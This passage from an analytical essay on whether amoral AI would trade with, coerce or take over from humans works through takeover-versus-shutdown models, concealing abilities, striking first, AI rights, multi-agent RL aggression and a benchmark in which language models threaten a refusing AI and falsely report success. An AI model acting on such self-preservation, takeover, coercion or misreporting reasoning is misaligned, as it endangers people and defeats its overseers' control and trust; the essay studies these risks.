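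It might seem that Rosa's usefulness would end once the AI was better than she is at everything. The economic principle of *comparative advantage* shows that this is wrong. Suppose the AI and Rosa can each spend an hour either designing parts or repairing pumps:

| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | What one repair costs in designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Rosa | 1 | 1 | 1 |

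Suppose Rosa can make one design or do one repair in an hour, while an AI can make 100 designs or do 10 repairs. Each repair the AI does takes time in which it could have made 10 designs. If it gives Rosa 5 designs to do the repair instead, it gains 5. She gains 4, because she could have made only one design in that hour. Both are better off as long as she receives more than 1 and fewer than 10 designs for the repair.

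This works only if the AI's time is limited, and dealing with Rosa takes some of that time. If the AI has to spend four minutes explaining each repair to her, it gives up nearly 7 designs to gain 5. It would do better to do the repairs itself and leave her alone.

A bigger problem is that the price may be too low to live on. The AI will never pay Rosa more for a repair than the value of the designs it would give up by doing the repair itself. Suppose a new robot lets it do 50 repairs an hour, so that it gives up only 2 designs per repair. Both still gain from trade at any price between 1 and 2 designs. But if Rosa needs the equivalent of 3 designs an hour for food and rent, she can take the best wage on offer and still starve. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. Wages in that economy converge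 to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to do the same work.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, the economist Matthew Barnett guesses that human wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett doesn't expect people to starve, since they could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil even expect full automation to make most people much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments.

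That may well be right if people keep what they own. But someone who lives on dividends can't retaliate by refusing to work. If an amoral AI stopped paying her, it would lose nothing she provides and gain her shares. Her income depends entirely on whether those who enforce her property rights are strong enough to protect her and still want to.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than not trading, but an amoral agent could instead take what its partner has. Suppose the AI gains 5 designs an hour by trading with Rosa, but could get 8 an hour by taking over the land, water and electricity that she lives on. If it would lose the equivalent of 3,000 designs in taking them, it would make up the loss after 1,000 hours. Trade is safe when the weaker side's work is worth more than the resources that support it, or when the stronger side would lose a great deal by taking those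 resources.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Perhaps a powerful AI would usually find peace cheaper anyway. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI with goals different from ours is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. Powerful agents in nature and in human society usually settle into one of three relationships:

- *Mutualism.* Ethiopian wolves walk among young gelada monkeys without eating them. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys make it easier for them to catch rodents. Humans could harm bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops.
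- *Avoidance.* Humans and jellyfish hurt each other now and then, but it is easier for a swimmer to move away than to wipe out jellyfish. Criminal gangs and rival companies also tend to look for new markets before trying to destroy each other.
- *Indifference.* Humans hardly ever think about plankton.

Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI would be much more capable than any wolf, but denies that this would make it more likely to eliminate people. Greater capability makes it easier to eliminate people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. For example, an AI that wanted a rare orchid could build robots to search for it, or do the searching itself and pay humans to pick the flowers. On this view, the main reason humans don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to us.

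The examples show that a large difference in power doesn't automatically lead to conflict. But many of these relationships are peaceful because the two sides barely meet or want different things. Jellyfish, for example, don't live on land that humans want to build on. Brennan-Marquez admits that human indifference has been very bad for many rainforest species, and an AI with a use for Earth's surface would, like a logger, want the land that other species live on. Hume thought that property would be pointless if everyone had more than enough, because nobody would need to take from anyone else. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more resources.

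The claim about capability also needs more support, because greater capability could help with everything without helping equally. If avoiding people takes an AI 10 units of resources and eliminating them takes 100, it will avoid them. If it becomes more capable and these amounts fall to 5 and 1, it has reason to eliminate them.

Mutualism can also be a form of domination. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might "farm" humans, and that this could be good for us, as domestication may have been for Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy finding food. Even if it were good for us, we would still be dominated, since a well-kept pet is dominated too, and a beekeeper looks after bees to take their honey. An AI that farmed humans would keep the peace with them and still have a reason to control them.

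### Would a paperclip maximizer rather trade?

Barnett (2024) makes a more direct case for trade in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which imagines a paperclip maximizer about as capable as a human. If it stole or committed fraud, people might shut it down, and then it couldn't make any paperclips. If the law let it own property and sign contracts, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. Barnett thinks the same is true of the vast majority of possible goals, with exceptions such as wanting to steal for its own sake.

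An AI of roughly human ability is much like Hobbes's breaker of covenants, who can't survive alone. As for stronger AIs, Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, doubts that any single AI will ever be able to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and expects AI systems to get jobs and trade their labor for property. Barnett also argues that as a takeover gets easier, an AI may gain less from it compared with compromise. For instance, an AI that already owns 90 percent of the world's wealth can gain only the other 10 percent.

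Suppose an AI holds 90 percent of all wealth, and a war for the rest would destroy 5 percent of everything and carry an 8 percent chance of leaving the AI with nothing. Fighting would leave it with about 87 percent of today's wealth on average, so it would do better to keep its 90 percent. But if the war destroyed only 1 percent and the chance of losing were 2 percent, fighting would leave it with about 97 percent on average. For an AI that wants as much as possible, Barnett's argument works only if the dangers of fighting don't shrink faster than the amount it could win.

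Steven Byrnes, who expects capable AI to be ruthless, replied to Barnett's post that the argument proves too little, because an amoral agent will look for profitable ways to break whatever laws it is under. An AI that can own property will get more paperclips than one that can't, but one that can own property *and* secretly release a pandemic may get more still. In Byrnes's example, an AI would double its net worth if the humans who keep mismanaging a joint contract fell ill and died, and it has a 40 percent chance of getting caught if it causes their deaths. Even if getting caught would cost it everything, its expected net worth is 1.2 times what it has now.

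Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war is wasteful, so some peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. On this view, rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails. Byrnes answers that the peaceful deal may be extortion. If an AI threatened humans with a pandemic, they would rather pay than suffer it, but the AI could demand far more five minutes later. Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts that it would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the AI would keep its bargains. Bargaining can also fail, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI.

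Barnett and Byrnes also disagree about whether social norms could protect humans who had become too weak to protect themselves. Barnett points out that people have norms against harming the elderly partly because they expect to be old one day. Today's AI systems could likewise expect to be weaker than tomorrow's, and so might support a norm against harming less capable agents. Byrnes thinks the word "norm" is misleading. Human norms are stable because nearly everyone cares about them and will punish the few who don't, even when they lose something by doing so. If nearly everyone were a sociopath, including police and judges, only rules that somebody had a selfish reason to enforce would last.

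Barnett's norm could still work if each generation of AI depended on the next and could be punished for its record. But the AI systems might then agree on a norm that protects older AI systems but excludes humans, just as some of Hobbes's contemporaries excluded heretics. Byrnes suggests that if AI systems don't care about humans, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and divide their property.

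An agreement among AIs to rob humans would need the same kind of trust that humans would want. Once the humans were gone, the weakest AI in the coalition would be the next one worth robbing, and its partners would have just shown how they treat those who can't retaliate. If it foresaw this, it would have a selfish reason to side with the humans, unless the others could assure it that they wouldn't rob it too.

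## Reasons to strike first

Most of the reasons for controlling people discussed so far come from what an AI agent could gain by doing so. Fear gives an agent a different kind of reason, which applies even if its goals are modest. The agent that runs the chemical plant may want nothing from the people around it and still have reason to worry about them, because its owners can switch it off.

### Attack from distrust

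In *Leviathan*, Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; distrust, which he calls "diffidence" and which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. An amoral agent has no use for glory in itself, but it can have the other two motives.

Hobbes takes people to be roughly equal, so each can hope to take what others have and knows that the others can hope for the same. Without a government, the most reasonable way to be safe is to strike first and keep overpowering others by force or trickery until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. Some people enjoy conquest and take more than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but Hobbes thinks they can't survive for long by defense alone, so they have to expand too.

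An agent that isn't greedy may therefore still attack if it thinks someone else might attack it. But fear gives it reason to do fewer things than greed would. A frightened agent wants to stop others from hurting it, which it can do by dominating them, removing them or moving out of their reach. Fear gives it no reason to make them work. If the plant's AI is afraid of Rosa, the technician, forcing her to repair pumps next to its power supply wouldn't make it safer, because she could damage the supply.

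### An AI that people may shut down

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, turns this kind of fear into a calculation. An AI earns a reward $r$ at every step while it is running. At each step there is a probability $p$ that people shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. If its discount factor is $\gamma$ and it submits to this arrangement forever, it can expect

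$$V_{\text{submit}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The AI can instead take over, for example by disabling the off switch or by overpowering people. This has a one-time cost $C$ and uses up one step's reward, but it always succeeds, and nobody can shut the AI down afterwards:

$$V_{\text{takeover}} = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, submission is worth about 50.25$r$ and takeover is worth 99$r$ minus its cost. The AI therefore gains by taking over if the cost is less than about 48.75$r$, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown per step, would gain only if the cost were less than about 3.74$r$. An AI that values reward at the next step half as much as reward now would submit even if takeover had no cost and the chance of shutdown were 50 percent at every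 step, because the reward it would give up now is worth more to it than its future safety.

If people never shut the AI down, submission is worth 100$r$ and takeover at most 99$r$. The AI therefore gains nothing from a takeover except safety from shutdown, so the model is a good way to study fear on its own. Saklakov represents an AI that cares about people by making $C$ enormous. For an amoral agent, $C$ includes only practical losses, such as damaged equipment.

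The assumption that takeover always succeeds matters a great deal. Suppose it succeeds with probability $q$, the AI pays $C$ either way, and failure leaves it with nothing. It should then try only if

$$99\,q\,r - C > 50.25\,r$$

If trying costs nothing, the chance of success has to be above about 0.51. If trying costs 10$r$, it has to be above about 0.61. The threshold also depends on how likely people are to shut the AI down:

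| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of submitting | Chance of success that justifies a free attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100$r$ | None |
| 0.1% | 91.0$r$ | Above 92% |
| 1% | 50.3$r$ | Above 51% |
| 5% | 16.8$r$ | Above 17% |

If people become more willing to shut down an AI because they distrust it, they may stop it before it tries to take over. But if they don't stop it in time, their willingness to shut it down gives it a reason to attempt a takeover even when it will probably fail.

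### What the AI might lose by taking over

In this model, the AI earns as much after a takeover as before, as if people had contributed nothing. An AI that depends on human cooperation would lose some of those earnings even if its takeover were certain to succeed. Suppose the plant produces only 60 percent as much without willing technicians and suppliers. A takeover that is certain to succeed is then worth 59.4$r$, so the AI would give up at most about 9$r$ to achieve it. If output fell by half, the takeover would be worth 49.5$r$, and the AI would do better to submit even if it had to give up nothing to take over.

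Shutdown might also be less bad for the AI than the model assumes. If its final goal is to increase the company's profits, it would rather have a replacement that also increases them than an idle plant. If the replacement achieves 40 percent as much per step by the old AI's standards, submission is worth about 70$r$, and a free attempt at takeover is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 71 percent of the time. This doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its own reward counter, because the replacement's work wouldn't add to it.

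Other omissions make the AI look safer than it is. The model compares taking over now with never taking over, which leaves out waiting and attacking later. Saklakov accepts that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced the losses from a takeover attempt. Suppose the AI's chance of success is 40 percent today and will be 90 percent in ten steps. Attacking now is worth 39.6$r$ and submitting forever is worth 50.25$r$, but submitting for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82$r$.

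Saklakov concludes, partly from single-agent theorems about shutdown, that an AI with no built-in objection to harming people will almost inevitably have an incentive to get rid of the off switch. But the thresholds in Saklakov's model support only the weaker claim that whether an amoral AI has this incentive depends on its patience, its odds of success and what it would lose. The incentive alone also doesn't give the AI more reason to dominate people than to escape to a computer they can't reach.

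The owners can make the same calculation. Saklakov argues that peace can last only if the AI would lose by attacking and people know this. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who know that will shut it down first. An AI that means no harm may still be in danger from people who can't tell. The argument leaves out the possibility that the two sides could talk to each other.

### Why they might not make a deal

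*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational opponents sometimes fight even though war is wasteful. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

More generally, let $w$ be side A's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be what the war costs each side, as a share of the prize. Both prefer peace to war if A's share $x$ lies in the *bargaining range*

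$$w - c_A < x < w + c_B$$

This range always exists if war causes losses, neither side enjoys gambling and the prize can be divided. Even a dispute over an off switch could allow a compromise, because an AI could run on fewer computers or for fewer hours instead of being shut down completely. Fearon thinks the sides can usually use side payments or lotteries to share a prize that seems indivisible. Mafia bosses, for instance, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

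He finds two better explanations for war between rational opponents. One is private information. If each side is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing the truth may be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russia underestimated Japan's army and refused to compromise. Japan couldn't just announce that its army was good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

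An AI that could shut down the regional power grid would have the same problem. People may think it is bluffing if it only tells them that it can, but if it shows them how, their engineers will fix the weakness. It may also hide abilities that would frighten people into switching it off, which leaves them too confident that they could win a conflict with it.

The other explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and can't commit now to keeping it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to prevent it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

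In the $100 example, whether the two sides can keep to a split depends on how large the advantage of surprise is. If whoever strikes first wins 60 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $40, so neither side gains by attacking as long as each gets between $40 and $60. If the first to strike wins 80 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $60, and no split can give both sides that much. Both would still be better off with $50 each, but neither could trust the other not to attack.

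Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to leave countries with no acceptable deal. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other disagreements harder to settle. The advantage could be larger with AI, since software can copy itself or attack a network in seconds, and people can cut the power just as quickly.

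Even severe problems of this kind don't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. We can use these conditions to identify when an AI and its owners could fail to reach a deal, but not to predict how often they will fail.

### When one side is getting stronger

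A commitment problem can also arise when everyone agrees on who is stronger today. Suppose people are stronger than an AI now but expect to be weaker soon. Fighting today is worth as much to them as a steady 20% share of everything at stake, after subtracting the losses from war. If they wait, the AI will have no reason to leave them more than 15% in any later period, because by then they would rather accept that than fight.

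The AI doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it offers them everything today. With a discount factor of 0.99, this one period counts for only 1 percent of the total. People who accept the offer get

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.15 \approx 0.16$$

This is less than 0.2, so the humans attack even after the most generous offer the AI can make today. If war is worth 0.6 to the AI, a permanent human share of 0.3 would be better for both sides than war, but the AI can't be held to it once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining side in this kind of war fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no later attack.

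A sudden jump in the AI's abilities is more dangerous than a gradual rise because it leaves no time to compensate people. If the value of war to people fell by no more than about 0.008 per period, the AI could make up for each drop by letting them have everything in that period.

The AI would prefer to wait, since its position improves with time. But once it expects an attack, it has a reason to strike first. Suppose it gets 0.6 if people attack it, 0.7 if it attacks them first, and 0.84 if they accept its offer and let it grow. Attacking is its best choice if it thinks they are more than 58 percent likely to attack. In this example they are certain to attack if they get the chance, so the AI strikes first. It does so because people are afraid of what it will be able to do later, and they can see that they have given it a reason to attack. Neither side wants the other's property for its own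 sake.

A rising power can sometimes avoid being attacked by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. An AI might similarly accept a limit on its computing power if people could check that it was complying.

Concessions can also make matters worse if they shift the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to demand more, and a destructive war followed. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies fights over such concessions, first strikes and wars against a rising power. Similarly, people could hand over a data center to keep an AI peaceful and find that it then had the computing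 power to demand another.

### How the law might push both sides to attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes a clash between people and capable AI systems more likely. The law treats an AI as property, so its owner may copy, change or delete it at will. A company will want to replace an AI whose goals overlap 40 percent with its own if it can get one whose goals overlap 80 percent. Police and courts would help the company if the old AI resisted. The AI also has no lawful way to earn anything for its own goals, because the company owns all its time and everything it makes.

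They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Both sides aim for permanent results, because an enemy that recovers may strike back. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
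|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. In Hobbes's terms, the extra 2,000 a side gets by attacking a peaceful opponent is gain, and the 1,000 it keeps by attacking a hostile one is safety. An AI in this game would therefore attack even if it had nothing to fear.

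The numbers are invented, but their order determines the result. That order is based on the assumptions that a successful attack is worth a great deal, that attackers have the advantage, and that a war started by both sides destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore shows what would follow if these assumptions were true, but it isn't evidence that they are.

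Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, they argue, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can. A right not to be switched off might help a little. Suppose people still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather exploit it than leave it alone for 3,000. This arrangement subordinates the AI to humans, and it is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, people couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. They would also be tempted to revoke the right, since whatever the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

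### Contracts, property and lawsuits

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce an ordinary bargain, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

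When a vaccine is traded for computing time without a contract, whoever receives their side first does best to keep it and give nothing back. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, both sides do better by keeping the bargain, which gives each a payoff of 3. The AI also needs the right to sue over injuries, because an offer from someone who may legally destroy you is more like a threat. It needs property rights so that nobody can confiscate what it earns. When the Inquisition in Portugal targeted rich merchants and seized their assets, foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there.

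Each exchange gains a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and an attack can happen only once. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The prospect of continued trade is meant to give both sides a reason to respect the AI's rights that doesn't depend on caring about its welfare.

The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just mean that more exchanges are needed, but if the AI discounts the future steeply enough, no number of exchanges will do. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per exchange, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which is more than 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. To meet that threshold, the AI would have to value next year at least 80 percent as much as this year if there is one exchange a day, and more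 than 99 percent as much if there is one a month. Frequent trade therefore protects people much better than occasional trade.

The model also assumes that trade creates new wealth forever, while the payoff for attacking is fixed at 5,000. But an AI that had seized every factory could keep producing wealth too. The comparison should be between what the AI could produce with people and what it could produce without them, and the model has no figure for production without people.

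Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because an AI that trades peacefully with people who are about to attack it ends up with nothing. The situation is then a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100, the AI does better by trading only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below about 9 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 91 percent if trade is worth 15,000. Making peace more valuable reduces the danger from distrust but doesn't remove it.

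Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still take an AI's work for nothing. Giving up that free labor would be a believable sign that people intended to cooperate. Fearon thinks a small number of countries could easily solve a stag hunt by talking. This may be harder for an AI, which has to judge the intentions of many companies and governments, any of which might attack it.

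### What if the AI is too strong to care?

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to defeat people at no risk and do everything better without them would have no use for contracts. Their proposal is for "moderate-power" systems, which might win a war against people but might also lose. Rights make little difference to weaker systems, which people can control anyway, or to much stronger ones, which could destroy people regardless of the law.

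One reply is that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before the losses from war and the gains from trade stopped mattering to it. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked before anyone could respond. If war destroyed 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning everything left, each could expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40 percent. Comparative advantage could also keep human work useful to an AI that was better at everything. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might prefer to let them starve.

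People could also make war more damaging for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In Saklakov's model, these have different effects. Owners might use an off switch on a peaceful AI, so the switch can raise the chance of shutdown that gave the AI a reason to strike first. A system that reacts only to an attack increases what the AI would lose by attempting a takeover and leaves a peaceful AI alone. This makes it the better deterrent, provided the AI believes the system won't go off by mistake.

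### Could rights speed up an AI's rise?

An AI that can own property can buy computers, weapons and political influence. It might trade peacefully until it no longer needed people, then attack when they had lost any chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously, but they argue that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack almost at once, so the worst that rights could do is delay the war and make it more destructive.

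The strength of this reply depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose people would have a 50 percent chance of winning an early war, and that granting rights would have a 60 percent chance of bringing lasting peace but would otherwise lead to a late war that people would certainly lose. People would then have a 60 percent chance of survival with rights. Without rights, their chance would be 50 percent if an early war were certain, but 85 percent if it were only 30 percent likely, in which case granting rights would be a mistake. The case for rights is therefore strongest if the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation accurately.

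Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or influence, and could require them to record how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or a broad right to privacy, since hidden abilities make it harder for each side to judge who would win a conflict. Fines can deter an AI that has property and contracts to lose, but couldn't deter one that already expected to be destroyed. The fines would have to reflect how much a violation helped the AI become uncontrollable, even if no one had been hurt yet.

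They also expect trade to prevent the kind of war that a declining side starts, because trade makes both sides richer. But in Fearon's example peace already leaves both sides richer than war would, and they still fight because the stronger side can't commit to sharing. Suppose trade increased the total by 40 percent. If people kept their 15 percent share, they would have 0.21 and would rather wait than attack. But a stronger AI could keep the whole increase and leave them with 0.15, unless they could still withhold something it needed.

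The duties have a similar weakness, because a fine deters an AI only while someone can collect it. An AI that is one purchase away from being uncontrollable may expect never to pay. The people enforcing the limits would have to notice that purchase and stop it in time. If they doubted they could, they would have the same reason to attack early as any other declining power.

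## How AI agents have treated others they could coerce

Saklakov's model predicts what an AI would do if it had no scruples and always calculated correctly. Few real systems fit that description. The closest are programs that learn by trial and error from a reward that counts only their own gains. The language models that companies now use as agents fit less well, because they learned from human text and their developers trained them to behave decently.

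An experiment is good evidence about amoral agents if the agent had no moral motives and could advance its goal by controlling others. The evidence is weaker if the agent knew it was being tested, or if it may have been copying what a human boss or a fictional robot would do.

### Learning to shoot a rival

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, placed two learning programs in a simple video game called Gathering. A program got a reward of 1 for each apple it picked up, and a new apple grew in the same place after a delay. Each program could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other program from the game for a while. The hits brought no reward themselves, so a program could gain from firing only by having the apples to itself while the other was gone.

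After 40 million steps of practice, the programs fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less when apples grew back quickly. More patient programs were more aggressive, because aiming takes time now and the extra apples come later. But when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, even the patient programs had no reason to fire. Hume expected much the same of people who had more than enough of everything.

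Programs with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so doing it well takes a more capable program. Greater capability had the opposite effect in their other game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Hunting together is the harder skill here, and the larger networks did more of it. This supports Brennan-Marquez's view that greater capability doesn't by itself make an agent more hostile.

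Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful players of Gathering against aggressive ones and averaged their scores. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. A player could fire out of greed, to get all the apples, or out of fear, because a player that never fired back spent much of the game out of play. These motives are close to Hobbes's first two causes of quarrel, though the programs were not trained on his writing.

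### Guarding a territory

The apples in Gathering always grew back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied twelve players who could use up their supply of apples. At each step, an empty spot had a 10 percent chance of growing a new apple if five or more apples were nearby, and a 1 percent chance if one or two were. With none nearby, the spot stayed bare until the next round. A hit from the beam removed a player for 25 steps.

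At first the players wandered at random and found plenty of apples. They soon stopped using the beam, since it gained them nothing. By about the 900th round they were so good at harvesting that they began to strip the map of apples. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

From about round 1,500, the players learned that hitting a rival with a beam left more apples for themselves. At first they did this only when apples were very scarce, but later they also did it when apples were plentiful. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because so many players were out of the game at any moment that the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players often used up the apples before the round ended.

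The fighting therefore helped the group, though no player was trying to help it. The players also fought more than was best for the group. Each player did better by firing, no matter what the others did, but together they would have collected the most if seven of them had held their fire.

In another version, only one of the twelve players had a beam. This player could interfere with the others at will and they couldn't retaliate, so it had something very close to domination in Pettit's sense. It drove the others out of a small area and harvested that area carefully, while they stripped the rest of the map. It ended up with more apples than they did.

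Walls had a similar effect when everyone had a beam. If a region had a single entrance, the first player that learned to guard it could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was more fertile than the rest, the others never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, it was harder to keep others out, so learning first gave no advantage and the players' rewards were more equal.

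These programs are about as amoral as an agent can be. They had no human text to imitate and no awareness of being tested. But a player could only remove a rival or leave it alone. It couldn't make another player pick apples for it, and as Perolat and colleagues point out, it couldn't bargain either. The games show that an agent with no desire for power can learn to exclude others from scarce resources when doing so is easy, but not whether it would rather pay others or force them to work. Researchers still use such games, and *SocialJax* (2025) offers a suite of them for testing newer learning methods.

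### A subordinate that always refuses

Unlike the apple pickers, language models can make threats. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do so when another AI won't cooperate. Their test, Manager Coercion Bench, is set in a fictional analytics company. The model needs a small piece of office work, such as a tidied data file, that only another AI, Atlas, can do. The instructions say Atlas will be decommissioned if the work isn't done. Atlas, usually played by the model Claude Haiku 4.5, politely refuses every time.

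The model can send Atlas another message, report that the work is finished, or report that it failed. A nine-step scale measures how much pressure the model applies, starting with a plain request at step 1. Rewording the task ranks slightly higher, attacking Atlas's competence ranks higher still, and the top two steps are threats to Atlas's standing and existence. In the main version, the model labels its own messages. In another version, it never sees the scale, and a separate model scores the conversation.

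Brazilek and colleagues tested six models: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In each version, every model attempted each of ten tasks three times, in conversations of up to 12 turns.

| Models and setting | Conversations with a threat to Atlas's existence |
|---|---|
| Four non-Anthropic models, as Atlas's peer, scale visible | 89 of 120 (74%) |
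| Two Anthropic models, as Atlas's peer, scale visible | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Four non-Anthropic models, as Atlas's peer, scale hidden | 109 of 240 (45%) |
| Four non-Anthropic models, as Atlas's manager, scale hidden | 166 of 240 (69%) |
| All six models, told not to coerce | 0 |

The Anthropic models seldom did more than reword the request. GPT-5.2 went from moderate pressure to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated to threats steadily. DeepSeek threatened Atlas in nearly every conversation but returned to polite requests in the longer ones. Grok and Gemini were no less coercive when Atlas was a copy of themselves. When Atlas gave a real scheduling conflict as its reason, Grok and GPT-5.2 became somewhat less coercive, but Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened it every time. Brazilek and colleagues have since added newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5,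 to a public leaderboard.

Because Atlas always refused, the test measures how readily a model makes threats but can't show that making them benefits the model. An amoral agent might well have threatened Atlas too. Suppose the finished work is worth 1 to the agent, and it thinks a threat has a 5 percent chance of working. Sending the threat takes no resources, so its expected value is 0.05, while giving up is worth 0.

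Other results fit an amoral agent less well. A single instruction not to coerce eliminated the threats, and an amoral agent would obey it only if following instructions were part of its goal. Giving the model the title of manager made threats much more common, though it gave the model no new way to carry them out. The title might make a threat more believable, but the models were also trained on a lot of text about managers, and it seems at least as likely that they were behaving as they expected a manager to.

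Grok and Gemini lied far less when they had an easy alternative. With no way to report failure, each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. When they could report failure, Grok never falsely claimed success and Gemini did so once. This is what one would expect if lying were an instrumental goal. Their threats, however, continued even when they could simply have reported that Atlas had refused.

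It is hard to say how much the models suspected a test, because only DeepSeek's reasoning was fully visible. DeepSeek mentioned the possibility in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer. It threatened Atlas at nearly the highest possible rate in both roles, so the suspicion didn't restrain it.

Ozerov, commenting on the study online, suggested that some of the harshest messages may have been helpful, because if the model believed Atlas faced decommissioning, telling it so might save it. One of the authors replied that they had also run the test without mentioning any danger to Atlas, and that models still made the most severe threats, though some did so a little less often. This makes Ozerov's explanation less likely, but a model could still infer that a useless assistant would be replaced.

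Ozerov also suggested giving the model a tool that really deletes Atlas. At present the model can threaten Atlas but has no power over it, so the model doesn't dominate Atlas. With the tool, researchers could see whether a model carries out a threat that has failed, and whether it tells the next Atlas what happened to the last one. An amoral agent would gain little by deleting a stubborn subordinate unless the replacement was more obedient or other subordinates heard about the deletion.

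### Blackmailing a person

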